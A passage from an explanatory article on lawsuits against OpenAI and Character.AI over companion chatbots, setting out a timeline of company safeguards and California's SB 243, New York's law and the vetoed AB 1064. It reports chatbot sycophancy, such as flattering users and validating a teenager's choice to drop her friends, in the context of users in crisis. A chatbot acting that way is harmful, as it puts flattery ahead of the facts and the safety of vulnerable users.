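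### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Character.AI made several changes as these cases accumulated. Some altered what the companies train their models to do, while others added safeguards without changing that objective.

| Date | Change | Objective or guard |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained against sycophancy | Objective |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls, including quiet hours and alerts about possible acute distress | Guard |
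| October 2025 | OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to handle distress, delusions and emotional reliance better | Objective, for sensitive conversations |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI finished ending open-ended chats for users under 18 | Guard |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI began using age prediction to apply teenage protections in ChatGPT | Guard |

The earliest and broadest change to an objective came 19 days before the Raines filed the first of these suits against OpenAI, so their suit can't have caused it, although Garcia's case had already shown chatbot companies that they might face similar suits. The October retraining is better evidence of legal pressure, but it also followed months of news reports about users in crisis.

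OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten days after the order that joined the twelve cases. The company cited low use, but the model had also become a legal risk.

Most of the safeguards depend on age. Six of the eight people at the center of the first suits were adults, and neither parental controls nor age prediction would have protected them. Character.AI's restriction is the most drastic on the list. It removed a group of loyal users entirely, which few companies do in response to complaints, but it left adults with chatbots that could still flatter them.

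### Laws on companion chatbots

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and take steps to limit the sexually explicit material that minors see, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports. The law also requires them to:

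- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- report to the state each year, from July 2027, on how often they refer users to crisis services

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts those that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

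Neither law mentions flattery. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old that dropping all her friends is brave can still comply with SB 243 if it has a crisis protocol and reminds her every three hours that it is AI. These reminders may also do little, since knowing that a reply came from an AI did not protect people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep companion chatbots from encouraging greater engagement. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

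California's legislature did pass a separate bill, AB 1064, that described sycophancy almost exactly. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of the facts or the child's safety. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using the chatbots entirely. Later that month, Character.AI announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats with its characters.
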